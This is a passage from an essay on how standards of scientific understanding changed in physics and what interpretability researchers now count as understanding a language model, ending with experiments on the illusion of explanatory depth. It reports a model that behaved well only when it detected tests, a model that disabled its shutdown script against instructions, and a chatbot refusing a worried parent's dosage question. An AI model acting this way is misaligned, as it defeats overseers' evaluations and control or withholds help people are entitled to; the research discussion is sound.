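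Leibniz had rejected attraction because he thought it explained nothing, but by around the time of the French Revolution it had become the model of a good explanation, at least in Paris. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, in *On the Methods of Theoretical Physics* (1892), describes how mathematicians there imagined matter as a collection of points with forces acting between them across empty space. They treated these forces as the causes of phenomena, though they thought the forces themselves could not be explained further. To them, explaining a phenomenon meant calculating it from the forces.

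Physicists had stopped asking what conveys gravity, but the question turned out to have an answer, so the older demand for one was not simply a mistake. In the nineteenth century, Michael Faraday thought of forces as working from point to point through the space between bodies. In Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's account in 1915, gravitational effects also spread from place to place and take time to arrive.

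### Kelvin's models and Boltzmann's pictures

By the late nineteenth century, mechanics had become so familiar that some physicists used it to define understanding. In 1884 Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent, told an audience in Baltimore, "I can never satisfy myself until I can make a mechanical model". According to Today in Science History's *Make a mechanical model*, the words come from a listener's shorthand notes and may not be exact, and Kelvin left them out when he published the lectures as a book twenty years later. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner quote a similar but more general statement, in which he said that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it.

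A mechanical model, in this sense, is an arrangement of ordinary moving parts, such as springs, wheels or spinning tops, that behaves like the thing one wants to understand. Kelvin applied the test to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light. He firmly believed that light was electromagnetic, but said he could not understand the theory because he could not make a mechanical model of all of it. He did not want to explain light by things that people understood even less. Many people who speak confidently about AI systems do not make Kelvin's distinction between believing a theory and understanding what it describes.

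Maxwell reached his equations with the help of a mechanical model. Boltzmann describes it as a set of cells with elastic walls, filled with whirling fluid, with friction rollers moving inside. Maxwell never claimed that space really contained this machinery, but some critics thought he had and ridiculed the model. He relied less on such details in his later work, and Heinrich Hertz and other physicists finished separating the equations from the models.

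Some physicists concluded that they should stop trying to explain anything. Gustav Kirchhoff treated force only as a convenient way to describe motion. In his view, Newton's achievement was finding that the motion of the planets is very simple to describe by giving their acceleration at each point. Hertz wanted to represent observed phenomena in bare equations, without colourful additions from the imagination.

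Boltzmann wanted to keep the models but change what physicists claimed about them. Physicists could treat models as pictures or analogies, without supposing that nature contained the same machinery. One benefit was that an analogy could fail in some respects and still be useful, whereas physicists could uphold a hypothesis only as long as everything agreed with it.

Analogies also let people apply knowledge of one subject to another without having to believe that the two were the same. The same equations govern the conduction of heat, the diffusion of one substance through another and the distribution of charge in a conductor. Boltzmann reports that physicists had tried to work out the friction in a gas, which is hard to measure, by measuring electric currents in a conductor of a suitable shape.

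In an 1899 lecture, quoted by Ribeiro and Videira in *Theory assessment and reality in Boltzmann’s epistemological thinking*, Boltzmann said that every theory is a mental picture and that none coincides with nature. He added that two quite different theories could be equally simple and fit the phenomena equally well, and would then be equally correct. De Regt, in *Kelvin’s dictum revived*, reads Boltzmann as showing how people can understand phenomena through models that nobody takes literally. Gimbel (2023), in *Bild-ing Science*, warns that Boltzmann used the word *Bild* (picture) in several ways, and that translating it simply as "model" is anachronistic. De Regt's reading is therefore partly a reconstruction, although Boltzmann's 1892 essay does defend mechanical analogies in much the way De Regt describes.

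If people excuse every failure of a theory by saying it is only a picture, no evidence can count against it. Boltzmann avoided this problem because, as Ribeiro and Videira explain, he let scientists invent theories freely but required them to change or abandon any that conflicted with experience. Interpretability researchers who call the features in a sparse autoencoder a useful picture of the network, rather than its real parts, need a similar rule.

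Physicists could also learn little about whether a picture was true from whether it was useful. Many of them relied on an ether that was supposed to carry light but does not exist. Others attacked the atomic theory on which Boltzmann had built his life's work, and the attacks grew stronger towards the end of his life. Physicists had accepted the theory within a decade or two of his death in 1906.

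The mechanical standard was already losing ground by then. In 1900 Wilhelm Wien proposed reversing Kelvin's programme by deriving mechanics from electromagnetism, and Miller, a historian of physics, reports that Boltzmann himself endorsed Wien's proposal in 1904. De Regt thinks quantum theory then refuted the idea that mechanical models lead to understanding everywhere. For the same reason, he rejects Salmon's causal-mechanical account as a universal theory of explanation. But biologists still explain how organisms work by describing their parts and how they interact. Kelvin's test still works reasonably well in biology, so its failure in fundamental physics is no reason to reject mechanistic explanations of neural networks.

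### Quantum theory and the demand for a picture

In 1925 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues developed matrix mechanics, which used arrays of numbers to calculate the light that atoms emit, without describing the path of any electron. The following year Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that gave the same results using a wave equation. Their dispute about which theory was better concerned *Anschaulichkeit*, a German word that can mean either that people can visualise something or that they can understand it intuitively.

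Schrödinger complained that matrix mechanics could not be visualized. He argued that people cannot really change their habit of thinking in space and time, and that "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". His demand was looser than Kelvin's, since his waves were not a mechanical model, but he still wanted to follow what happens from place to place and moment to moment.

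Heisenberg replied in 1927 by redefining intuitive understanding. He proposed that physicists understand a theory intuitively when they can work out its experimental consequences qualitatively in simple cases and are satisfied that it does not lead to contradictions, whether or not they can picture what it describes.

The size of an atom shows what he had in mind. An electron carries a negative charge and the nucleus a positive one, so one might expect the electron to fall in. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents this. Where Δ*x* is the spread in an electron's position, Δ*p* the spread in its momentum and ħ a very small constant,

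Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2

so squeezing an electron into a smaller space makes its momentum, and hence its energy of motion, larger. If an atom shrinks to half its size, the energy of motion goes up roughly four times, while the energy that the electric attraction releases only doubles. Below a certain size, shrinking costs more energy than it gains, so the atom stops there. Somebody who can reason like this has grasped why atoms do not collapse, without imagining an orbit.

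Schrödinger's waves did not really satisfy his own demand either. The wave for one electron spreads through ordinary space, but the wave for two electrons needs a space with six dimensions, and the wave for ten needs thirty. Physicists still often sketch waves because the sketches help them reason. De Regt (2001) concludes in *Space-time Visualisation and the Intelligibility of Physical Theories* that visualisation is an important tool for making a theory intelligible, but that physicists can do without it.

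By Heisenberg's definition, physicists have understood quantum mechanics for about a century. Yet in the 1960s Richard Feynman, who had done as much as anyone to extend the theory, said he thought it safe to say that nobody understands it. *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* contrasts this remark with de Regt's theory of understanding, whose first criterion closely resembles Heisenberg's definition. If meeting that criterion is enough for understanding, it is hard to see why physicists and philosophers still argue about how to interpret quantum mechanics.

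The paper considers several solutions and finds none of them plausible. One is that physicists understand quantum mechanics but do not understand quantum phenomena through it. This is awkward for de Regt, who wants an intelligible theory to help people understand phenomena. Another is that the notion of understanding has changed since Heisenberg's time. But then understanding would seem to depend more on when a person lived than on what they can do, since Heisenberg, who had the right theory, would not have understood quantum phenomena, while a student who learns the same theory today would.

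Quantum gravity is a case that physicists have not yet settled, and it goes further than Schrödinger feared. Its theories try to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, and in some of them space and time are absent from the basic description. De Haro and de Regt (2018), in *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity*, argue that physicists can still understand phenomena with such theories, which is impossible by Schrödinger's standard. They treat understanding as a skill, list tools that make the theories intelligible without spacetime, and give examples.

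No experiment has confirmed a theory of quantum gravity, so De Haro and de Regt can show at most that people can reason with one. The case is useful because nobody knows how it will turn out. Leibniz's demand looks stubborn to us because we know that Newton's theory succeeded. If theories without spacetime fail, Schrödinger's demand may come to seem sensible.

### Whether the standard or only the tools changed

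In *Scientific understanding* (2015), De Regt holds that people understand phenomena when they can use a theory to predict what a system will do, and that practising scientists think of understanding this way. On this view, vortices, mechanical models and waves are tools that help particular people use particular theories. The history can then be read as a change in which tools were in favour, while the test of understanding remained whether a person could reason with the theory.

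Newton's idea of attraction became easy to use without becoming less mysterious. A student who grows up with his theory soon learns to reason with it as easily as Leibniz reasoned about collisions. She can see without calculation that the Moon should raise the sea on the side of the Earth facing it. She can also see that the sea should rise on the far side, because the Moon pulls the Earth's centre harder than it pulls the water there. The philosopher Michael Scriven made a related point in 1962 when he wrote that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, since examinations test both.

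The trouble with defining understanding as the ability to reason with a theory is that the physicists who complained could already do this. Leibniz knew the inverse-square law well enough to build it into his own theory of vortices. Kelvin knew what Maxwell's theory implied about light. Feynman could use quantum mechanics better than almost all his contemporaries. By this definition, all of them understood the theories without realising it.

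That is plausible for Kelvin, who spoke of what it took to satisfy himself and may have mistaken his favourite tool for the test of understanding. It is much less plausible for Feynman, whose complaint did not depend on any one tool. *Understanding Physics* (2021) may explain his complaint. It argues that de Regt's and Grimm's accounts both leave out questions about what things are. A physicist can predict the result of an experiment perfectly and still be unable to say what the wave in the equation is. Leibniz made much the same complaint about gravitational attraction.

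There is also a risk of circularity. De Regt based his conception of intelligibility on Heisenberg's redefinition of *Anschaulichkeit*, so the history of quantum theory can hardly serve as independent evidence that Heisenberg's test was the right one.

Understanding probably had several requirements, only some of which changed. All the physicists in these episodes wanted theories to agree with observation and be free of contradictions, and they all valued being able to work out what a theory implies. They disagreed about whether a theory must also describe what the thing is in familiar terms, and physicists have generally asked for less of this over time.

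The gravity dispute also gives Ducheyne an objection to de Regt and Dieks, who make understanding depend on a match between a scientist's skills and the qualities he values in a theory, such as causal explanation or visualisability. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens wanted mechanical explanations and rejected Newton's universal attraction, so on their account he should have had difficulty understanding the theory. But Huygens followed Newton's argument and assessed it. He accepted that an inverse-square force holds the planets in their orbits, and he could say exactly which claim he disagreed with, that every particle of matter attracts every other. Ducheyne concludes that the condition is too strong, and that scientists can understand one another's positions qualitatively and quantitatively while disagreeing about what a proper explanation is.

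De Regt can reply that Huygens understood Newton's theory without accepting that it made gravity understandable. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner distinguish understanding a theory from understanding phenomena, and de Regt told Ducheyne that the criterion of intelligibility covers only the first step in understanding a theory. The reply seems right, but it means that people with different standards can agree on what a theory implies, and on which observations would count against it, before they agree on whether it explains anything. Two interpretability researchers could likewise agree on what should happen when they disable a proposed circuit, and accept the result, even if only one of them would then claim to understand the model.

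Michael Friedman, who proposed that science explains by unifying phenomena, objected to variable standards on a different ground. He wrote in 1974 that what counts as an explanation should not depend on the "changing tastes of scientists and historical periods". Historical examples cannot refute him, because he was making a claim about what ought to count. People can agree that Leibniz and Laplace used different standards and still think that one of them was mistaken. Cotes thought he had a reason to reject Leibniz's standard, and Heisenberg's standard could be applied where Schrödinger's could not. When physicists change a standard for good reasons, the change is closer to a correction than to a change of taste.

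### What these episodes can show about AI

These few episodes show that excellent scientists can be fully convinced of a standard of understanding that their successors abandon. We cannot infer from them how often this happens, because philosophers chose cases in which the standard was in dispute and had little reason to write about long periods of agreement. The cases also all come from physics, mostly from its most fundamental theories.

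These examples are also mostly of physicists who relaxed a requirement and got a better theory, but scientists have also relaxed requirements and gained nothing. Cotes complained that the followers of Aristotle gave each kind of thing its own hidden quality, said that its effects came from its nature, and so told us nothing. Leibniz feared that Newton was returning physics to this kind of explanation. He was wrong about Newton, but his fear was reasonable, and it is warranted today when someone says that a model refused a request because it has a cautious character.

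Physicists accepted an unexplained attraction and gained a short law that covered a huge range of phenomena and that anyone could check. Lillicrap and Kording's argument gives reason to doubt that anyone will find a comparably short law for what a language model does. Newton's success therefore gives little support to an engineer who claims to understand a model just because she predicts its behavior fairly well on familiar prompts.

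Gravity also stayed the same while people argued about it, during the century or so between the *Principia* and the generation that treated attraction as needing no explanation. But AI companies replace their models within months. If researchers took even ten years to settle on a standard, they would have developed it on systems that nobody uses any more, and would have to check whether it still suited current ones.

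In other respects AI researchers are much better off than Newton was. Newton could only guess at an ether, but a researcher who suspects that a component carries information from one place to another can remove it, run the model again on the same input and see what happens.

The largest difference from physics is that people make AI systems. Leibniz could not redesign gravity to make it more intelligible, but a developer can choose a design whose parts are easier to follow, perhaps with some loss of performance. Intelligible parts can therefore be a design requirement as well as a philosophical preference. Being able to shape the system also makes tests of understanding less reliable. If a company requires its engineers to predict a model's answers to a certain set of questions, it can train the model to answer those questions more predictably, and the engineers will score better without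 having learned anything about how it works.

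## What different groups now count as understanding an AI system

People who build, study and use AI systems apply several standards of understanding at the same time, often to the same model, whereas in physics one standard usually replaced another over decades. Suppose a father who is afraid of giving his two-year-old too much medicine asks a chatbot what dose of paracetamol would be dangerous, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Different groups would accept very different explanations of the refusal.

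All of them first need to know which part of the product caused the refusal. Barez and colleagues describe several ways companies block unwanted answers. A filter may stop a prompt before it reaches the model, or check the reply before the user sees it. The company may also add written instructions to the conversation, or train the model to decline certain requests. A researcher who studies the model's weights will learn nothing about a refusal that came from a filter. We will assume that safety training caused this refusal.

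### Reasons that a person can act on

The father wants to know what to type instead. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that what makes a system intelligible depends on a person's goals. They distinguish engineers, users and people whom a system affects without their using it. People in the last group can at most change what goes into the system, so they need to know which changes to the input would have changed the output. The father is in much the same position, although he does use the chatbot. "It would have answered if you had asked for the maximum safe dose" is enough of an explanation for him, and he can check it in a minute by rewording his question. If he gets another refusal, the explanation fails.

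An explanation of this kind need not describe how the system works. Zhou and Danks give the example of a system that outputs *x*² − *y*². It might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply (*x* − *y*) by (*x* + *y*). Someone who only wants to know what a different *x* would have done has no reason to care which method it uses.

People who rely on a system for their work need to know more. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) uses the example of a general practitioner who uses AI to help with a diagnosis. On Zhou and Danks's account, she has to know what the system is for and when it works well enough, for instance whether its advice is reliable for small children. They expected developers' design documents to contain much of this, which was reasonable for their main example, a face recognition system. But no design document lists everything a chatbot is for, and its developers may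 not know where it stops being reliable.

Zhou and Danks also hold that intelligibility has no value in itself. They argue that someone who can achieve all her goals with a black box has no clear reason to demand anything else. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test it against what users or affected people ask for. People often cannot tell whether a black box is serving their goals, which weakens the argument. For example, the father would have gone away satisfied if the chatbot had given him a fluent but wrong answer.

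### Success on a task

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim for a complete account of how networks work. In late 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) that it now judges its research by whether it helps with a task. The team chooses a long-term goal, such as catching a future model that is secretly working against its developers, and then a proxy task, which is a test on today's models with an objective result. Success on a good proxy task would convince the team that it was closer to the goal.

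Their main example comes from Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one. Researchers then used a steering vector, in this case a pattern of activity associated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

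The researchers could do this without knowing how the model detected tests. Nanda and colleagues count it as a success because it partly repaired an evaluation that had stopped working. Someone with a stricter standard would ask how the researchers know that 8 per cent is close to the rate in ordinary use, since subtracting the vector could have changed other things.

In another case, the researchers explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign that the model was protecting itself, but its chain of thought suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers added an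 instruction that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Like the explanation that satisfied the father, this one identifies a change to the input that changes the behaviour.

The new standard also led the team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how closely the autoencoders could reconstruct a model's activations with few active features. The reconstructions improved, but the researchers could not work out what a smaller error enabled anyone to do. They learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the results were mixed.

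Nanda thinks understanding can be useful despite the remaining gaps. According to a summary of an interview Robert Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025, detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through, if other techniques fill the gaps. These numbers are presumably illustrative, because nobody has a full list of the concepts a model uses.

A team with this standard would treat the chatbot's refusal to answer the father as a problem to fix. It would want the chatbot to answer worried parents and still refuse poisoners. The team would first try the simplest method, such as rewriting the instructions, and then perhaps a steering vector, which Barez and colleagues report can control refusals effectively. If the fix also worked on requests that the team had not used to develop it, the team would have understood the refusal well enough.

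One reader of Nanda and colleagues' statement objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse work if they had tried. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they think too many already do. They also accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task when the goal is understanding. Newton would have passed that test easily, because his law had to yield the orbits of the planets. So the objection is stronger against requiring research to be useful than against requiring it to pass a test.

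### A complete account of the mechanism

Soon afterwards, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which the DeepMind team had given up. Gao researches interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He compares some other approaches to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. Without knowing why such a fix worked, nobody can tell when it will fail. He also thinks knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to future models and can help researchers choose between hypotheses that behaviour alone can't tell apart, such as whether a model is behaving well or only pretending to.

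Gao has no watertight definition of full understanding, but he proposes ways to measure progress towards it. To test features, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to simulate the model's activations, and replace the real activations with the simulated ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanations contain the information its performance depends on. To test a circuit, researchers replace activity that should not matter if their account of the circuit is right, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Researchers therefore use weaker versions, and Gao wants them to move to stricter ones as their methods improve.

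Gao does report progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out another major type of component. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He says that a day's work is often enough to understand such a circuit fully. But these circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so the comparison with 2022 is not quite fair, as Gao acknowledges.

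A steering vector would show that the model's refusal to answer the father depends on a certain pattern of activity. By Gao's standard, this would not explain the refusal, because it would not show how the model gets from the word "dangerous" to that pattern, or what else the pattern does. A full explanation would trace the whole path from the word to the refusal, and the model would still refuse when researchers disabled everything outside that path. The father would have no use for this explanation, since it might not tell him how to reword his question.

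A reader of Gao's post argued that full human understanding is unattainable. A person who had to answer any question about a model without delegating to another system would need to hold all of its detail in her head. Even if she had unlimited time and could look up the details for each question, she could be certain of her answer only by showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. Good arguments that fall short of proof are also hard to give, because some components compensate when researchers disable others. The reader also wondered why anyone would still call the weaker aim of finding such arguments ambitious.

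AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that there may be no account of a terabyte-sized model short enough for people to grasp. It also notes that people cannot explain in detail how they make their own decisions. These objections are strong against an account of everything a model does, but weaker against a full account of one circuit. Gao also writes that full understanding might not be possible.

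### Short descriptions and laws of training

Lillicrap and Kording had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, in a paper addressed to neuroscientists, who had already begun to ask what they would do with complete information about a network. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training data. Those researchers would still have to decide what it means to understand how such a network computes.

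Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a system requires a compact description of it. By this standard, researchers can test many hypotheses about a complicated system and barely improve their understanding. They estimate that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go, so a discovery that ruled out half of them would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. They also report that networks trained on a standard set of natural images could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even these compressed versions.

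Some networks become simpler as they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network that has long seemed only to memorise its training data abruptly starts to get new examples right. Its internal complexity typically decreases at this point, as if it had replaced a list of examples with a rule. But the best-known cases involve small networks and tasks that have a short rule, such as arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording expect people to be good at building models where the world is simple, so grokking does not refute their view.

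They advise studying how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also study this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they do not consider understanding the training code enough. They accept that nothing about the learning process is hidden, yet call our understanding of it primitive, because researchers found today's training methods largely by trial and error.

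Some researchers want a theory of training that resembles mechanics in physics. It should start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments confirm, and cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. It should also be simple enough to give people insight, be useful to engineers, and have clear limits on where it applies. They do not want it to cover every detail, which they compare to making a map as large as the world.

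Some simple empirical laws already exist. A typical scaling law, for instance, relates a model's loss *L* to its number of weights *N*:

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + *A* / *N*^α

Here *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and researchers estimate *A* and α from experiments. If α is 0.3, doubling the number of weights removes about 19 per cent of the loss above *L*∞. A law that fits past models but mispredicts the next one's loss has failed, even if it seemed illuminating. By Simon and colleagues' standard, even an accurate law is incomplete until someone can derive it from how networks learn.

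A theory of this kind might one day predict how often a model will refuse harmless questions after a given amount of safety training, but it would not explain why the chatbot refused this particular father. A theorist could regard the prediction as a deep result even though it would not help him. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They hope mechanistic interpretability will answer these, and they compare the two fields to physics and biology.

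Simon and colleagues also note that researchers in mechanistic interpretability do not share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many informally assume that a network's activations encode variables, that its layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms people can understand to some degree. Two researchers who both say they have found the mechanism of a refusal may therefore have met different requirements. Simon and colleagues see growing demand for more rigorous foundations and cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

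### Six programmes in one field

Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six orientations. The last column of the table gives their judgement of how well each would hold up if a model were deceiving the people studying it.

| Orientation | What researchers want to find out | Main measures of success | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Which interventions make models safer now | Performance on proxy tasks | Medium |
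| Ambitious | The complete causal mechanism | Faithful explanations that let people simulate the model | High |
| Developmental | How abilities and mechanisms form in training | Measurable transitions that match the formation of a mechanism | Unknown |
| Across time | How to predict and control later behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Unknown |
| Introspective | What models can report about themselves | Agreement between the reports and the actual mechanisms | Low |
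| Automated | How to analyse large models with little human labour | Coverage, scale, robustness and faithfulness | Low |

The high rating for the ambitious orientation is presumably for what it would offer if it succeeded, since Barez and colleagues say its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings.

Two of the orientations are about training but have different standards for success. Developmental researchers mainly want to explain how a model's abilities form. Researchers who work on interpretability across time want to predict important properties before training ends, and to intervene if something is going wrong. If an early warning signal reliably predicted that a model would refuse too many harmless questions, the second group could use it straight away, but developmental researchers would still want to know why it worked.

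Researchers who rely on a model's introspection could ask the chatbot why it refused. It might reply that the question mentioned a dangerous dose, and the father would probably be satisfied. Barez and colleagues would treat this reply as a hypothesis and test it, for example by rewording the question or by suppressing the feature that the chatbot said caused the refusal.

In the automated orientation, a description of a feature can get a high score without any person having read it. In the classic procedure, one language model proposes the description, and a second uses it to predict when the feature will be active in new texts. The score measures how well these predictions correlate with the real activations. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, for instance 5 per cent. For a million features, that means 50,000 descriptions, which would take one expert more than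 two years of full-time work at five minutes each. If nobody has time to read the analysis, people may have good evidence that a correct explanation exists, but they do not yet understand the model.

The field also grew out of communities with different histories. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe a clash between early mechanistic interpretability researchers, who published much of their work on blogs and forums, and academics who were already studying the internals of language-processing networks. Many of the academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods, and the newcomers replied that their detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Thomas Kuhn, because it has many intriguing results but little agreement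 on a framework for them. We can't tell from statements of aims like these how many researchers hold each view.

### Different questions and real disagreements

Many of these differences arise because the groups ask different questions, not because they disagree. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka suggest that explainability generally concerns why a system produced an output and interpretability concerns how it works inside, although they say that neither term has a universally accepted definition. The father asks about one reply, Gao about the computation behind it, and Simon and colleagues about training in general. All three could get correct answers that don't contradict each other.

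To tell when a disagreement about understanding is real, Chen and colleagues recommend specifying who is supposed to understand what, and whether good performance constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. They are writing about whether machines understand, but the advice also applies to people. Suppose a colleague predicts a model's refusals well but cannot explain them. Two engineers could accept all the same facts about her and still disagree about whether she understands the refusals, because only one of them thinks that good predictions are enough.

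Nanda's team and Gao disagree about what counts as progress. Nanda's team no longer treats a smaller reconstruction error as a good measure of progress, because they cannot connect it to anything they want to achieve. One of Gao's main tests is closely related, since it replaces a model's activations with simulated ones and measures how much performance drops. He thinks researchers should try to improve such scores even while the methods are far from adequate. If a new method did better on this kind of test but not on any practical task, Gao could reasonably call it progress, while Nanda's team would want to see a use for it first.

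Evidence could help settle this disagreement. If methods that do better on Gao's tests later prove better at finding hidden goals or predicting behaviour, his tests measure something Nanda's team should also care about. The team's experience with sparse autoencoders counts against such a link, but it covers one family of methods over a fairly short period.

Lillicrap and Kording share the ambitious programme's goal of describing a trained network in a way people can understand, but they doubt that any compact description of a broadly capable network would work. Gao hopes that researchers could eventually produce an interpretable GPT-1, a version of OpenAI's first GPT language model whose workings people can follow. Such a model would be strong evidence against Lillicrap and Kording if people could use its description to write an equally good network directly, without training it. But it would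 not settle the matter for current models, because Lillicrap and Kording expect the difficulty to grow with the range of things a network can do.

The pragmatic and ambitious camps also disagree about how much understanding safety requires, which could affect which models companies release. According to Barez and colleagues, the ambitious camp argues that partial understanding cannot guarantee the safety of the next generation of models. Pragmatists reply that research can do a lot of good without full understanding. Both claims can be true, because an intervention may reduce a risk substantially without removing it. A company that has subtracted a steering vector and measured misaligned behaviour at 8 per cent still has to decide whether it knows enough to release the model. If it waits for a complete account of the mechanism, it may never release anything, and if it accepts success on a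 proxy task, it is relying on that task being similar enough to the situations in which the model will be used.

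## Experiments on how well people judge their own understanding

Whatever standard a group adopts for understanding a model, its members still have to judge whether they meet it. Psychologists have studied these judgements for more than twenty years, mostly by asking people about everyday things such as zippers. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on explanations of AI systems.

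### Rating a zipper before and after explaining it

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they can explain a mechanism in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes their procedure. Rozenblit and Keil taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and asked them to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, including zippers and can openers. For four of these, participants wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, answered a question that required understanding it, and then read an expert's explanation.

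According to Ylikoski, participants re-rated their initial knowledge after each stage, and the ratings fell strongly each time. Their own ignorance often shocked them. For example, most people know that a zipper's slider joins the two rows of teeth, but find they can't write down how it makes each tooth lock into place.

Participants judged other kinds of knowledge much more accurately, including national capitals, film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied children in kindergarten, second grade, and fourth grade. The second- and fourth-graders overestimated their understanding of devices but not of procedures.

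Using a chatbot is a procedure, so people may be fairly good at judging whether they can get a decent summary out of one, and much worse at judging whether they could explain how it writes the summary. English makes it easy to confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker. She wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People asked how well they understand a device may similarly answer the easier question of how well they can operate it.

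The fall in ratings is only indirect evidence of bias, because the later ratings are also people's own judgements, not test scores. It also doesn't show how well people discriminate between things they understand more and less well. Suppose someone rates her understanding of four devices at 6, 5, 4 and 3, then tries to explain them all and lowers the ratings to 4, 3, 2 and 1. Judged by her later ratings, the first were too high, but they put the devices in the same order. If the later ratings are right, she could already tell which device she understood best before she tried to explain them.

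Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil proposed, one of which is that people mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it. Someone looking at a bicycle can see how the pedals turn the wheel, and may not notice how little of this they could describe from memory. A neural network has no visible moving parts, but a chain of thought could have a similar effect because it shows the reader something that looks like a mechanism.

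People who understand a mechanism at one level can also feel that they understand the levels below it. Someone who learns that a car's brakes consist of pads and lines may feel that she also knows how the pads and lines work. Similarly, an engineer who learns that an attention head copies names may feel that she knows how the head finds the right name to copy.

The other two causes concern feedback. People rarely know in advance what a finished explanation would look like, so they can't tell how far they are from one. They also seldom have to explain how things work, so they have little experience of failing at it. The first problem is probably worse for interpretability researchers than for people thinking about zippers, because the field has not settled what a finished explanation of a model would contain.

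According to other psychologists, people also overestimate their knowledge more when it is socially desirable to have it, and they may confuse being able to look something up with knowing it. Both influences affect an engineer at an AI company, because colleagues expect her to understand the model and she can ask them about the parts she doesn't.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

Psychologists usually attribute the fall in ratings to people discovering gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain something. If that is the only cause, failing to explain a zipper should make people less sure that they understand zippers, but no less sure that they understand snow. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three online experiments.

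In one experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then re-rated all six. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five. How similar the devices were made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 327 people, added a control group who typed a copy of a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as the ratings of people who gave an explanation. The third experiment, with 264 people, mixed devices with natural phenomena and political questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. Explaining one thing again lowered ratings of the others, and copying text again had a smaller effect.

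People may lower their ratings the second time because they have had more time to think, or because they assume that a researcher who repeats a question suspects the first answer was exaggerated. Experiments without a control group will therefore overstate the effect of explaining. The second experiment also provided rather weak evidence that explaining a device lowers its rating more than copying text does. The reported *p*-value of 0.046 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The result for devices that participants had not explained was much clearer, partly because each person rated five of them.

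The basic fall in ratings is better supported. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports that people also rated their understanding of a political policy lower after trying to explain it, in a much larger sample than earlier studies used. The cause of the fall remains uncertain.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that people may have separate illusions about many mechanisms, and one failure makes them doubt their understanding of all of them, or that the illusion may be an instance of general overconfidence. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they included no procedures, such as baking biscuits, for which people don't normally show the illusion.

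If the second possibility is true, Ylikoski would have less reason to prefer Keil's experiments to Trout's argument from general overconfidence, because both would concern the same tendency.

Suppose an engineer tries and fails to explain why her model refuses certain requests. She then loses confidence in everything she believes about the model, including its training data, which she knows very well. If she was overconfident overall, her bias is now smaller. But she is no better at telling which of her beliefs to rely on, because she has lost confidence in the good ones as well as the bad ones.

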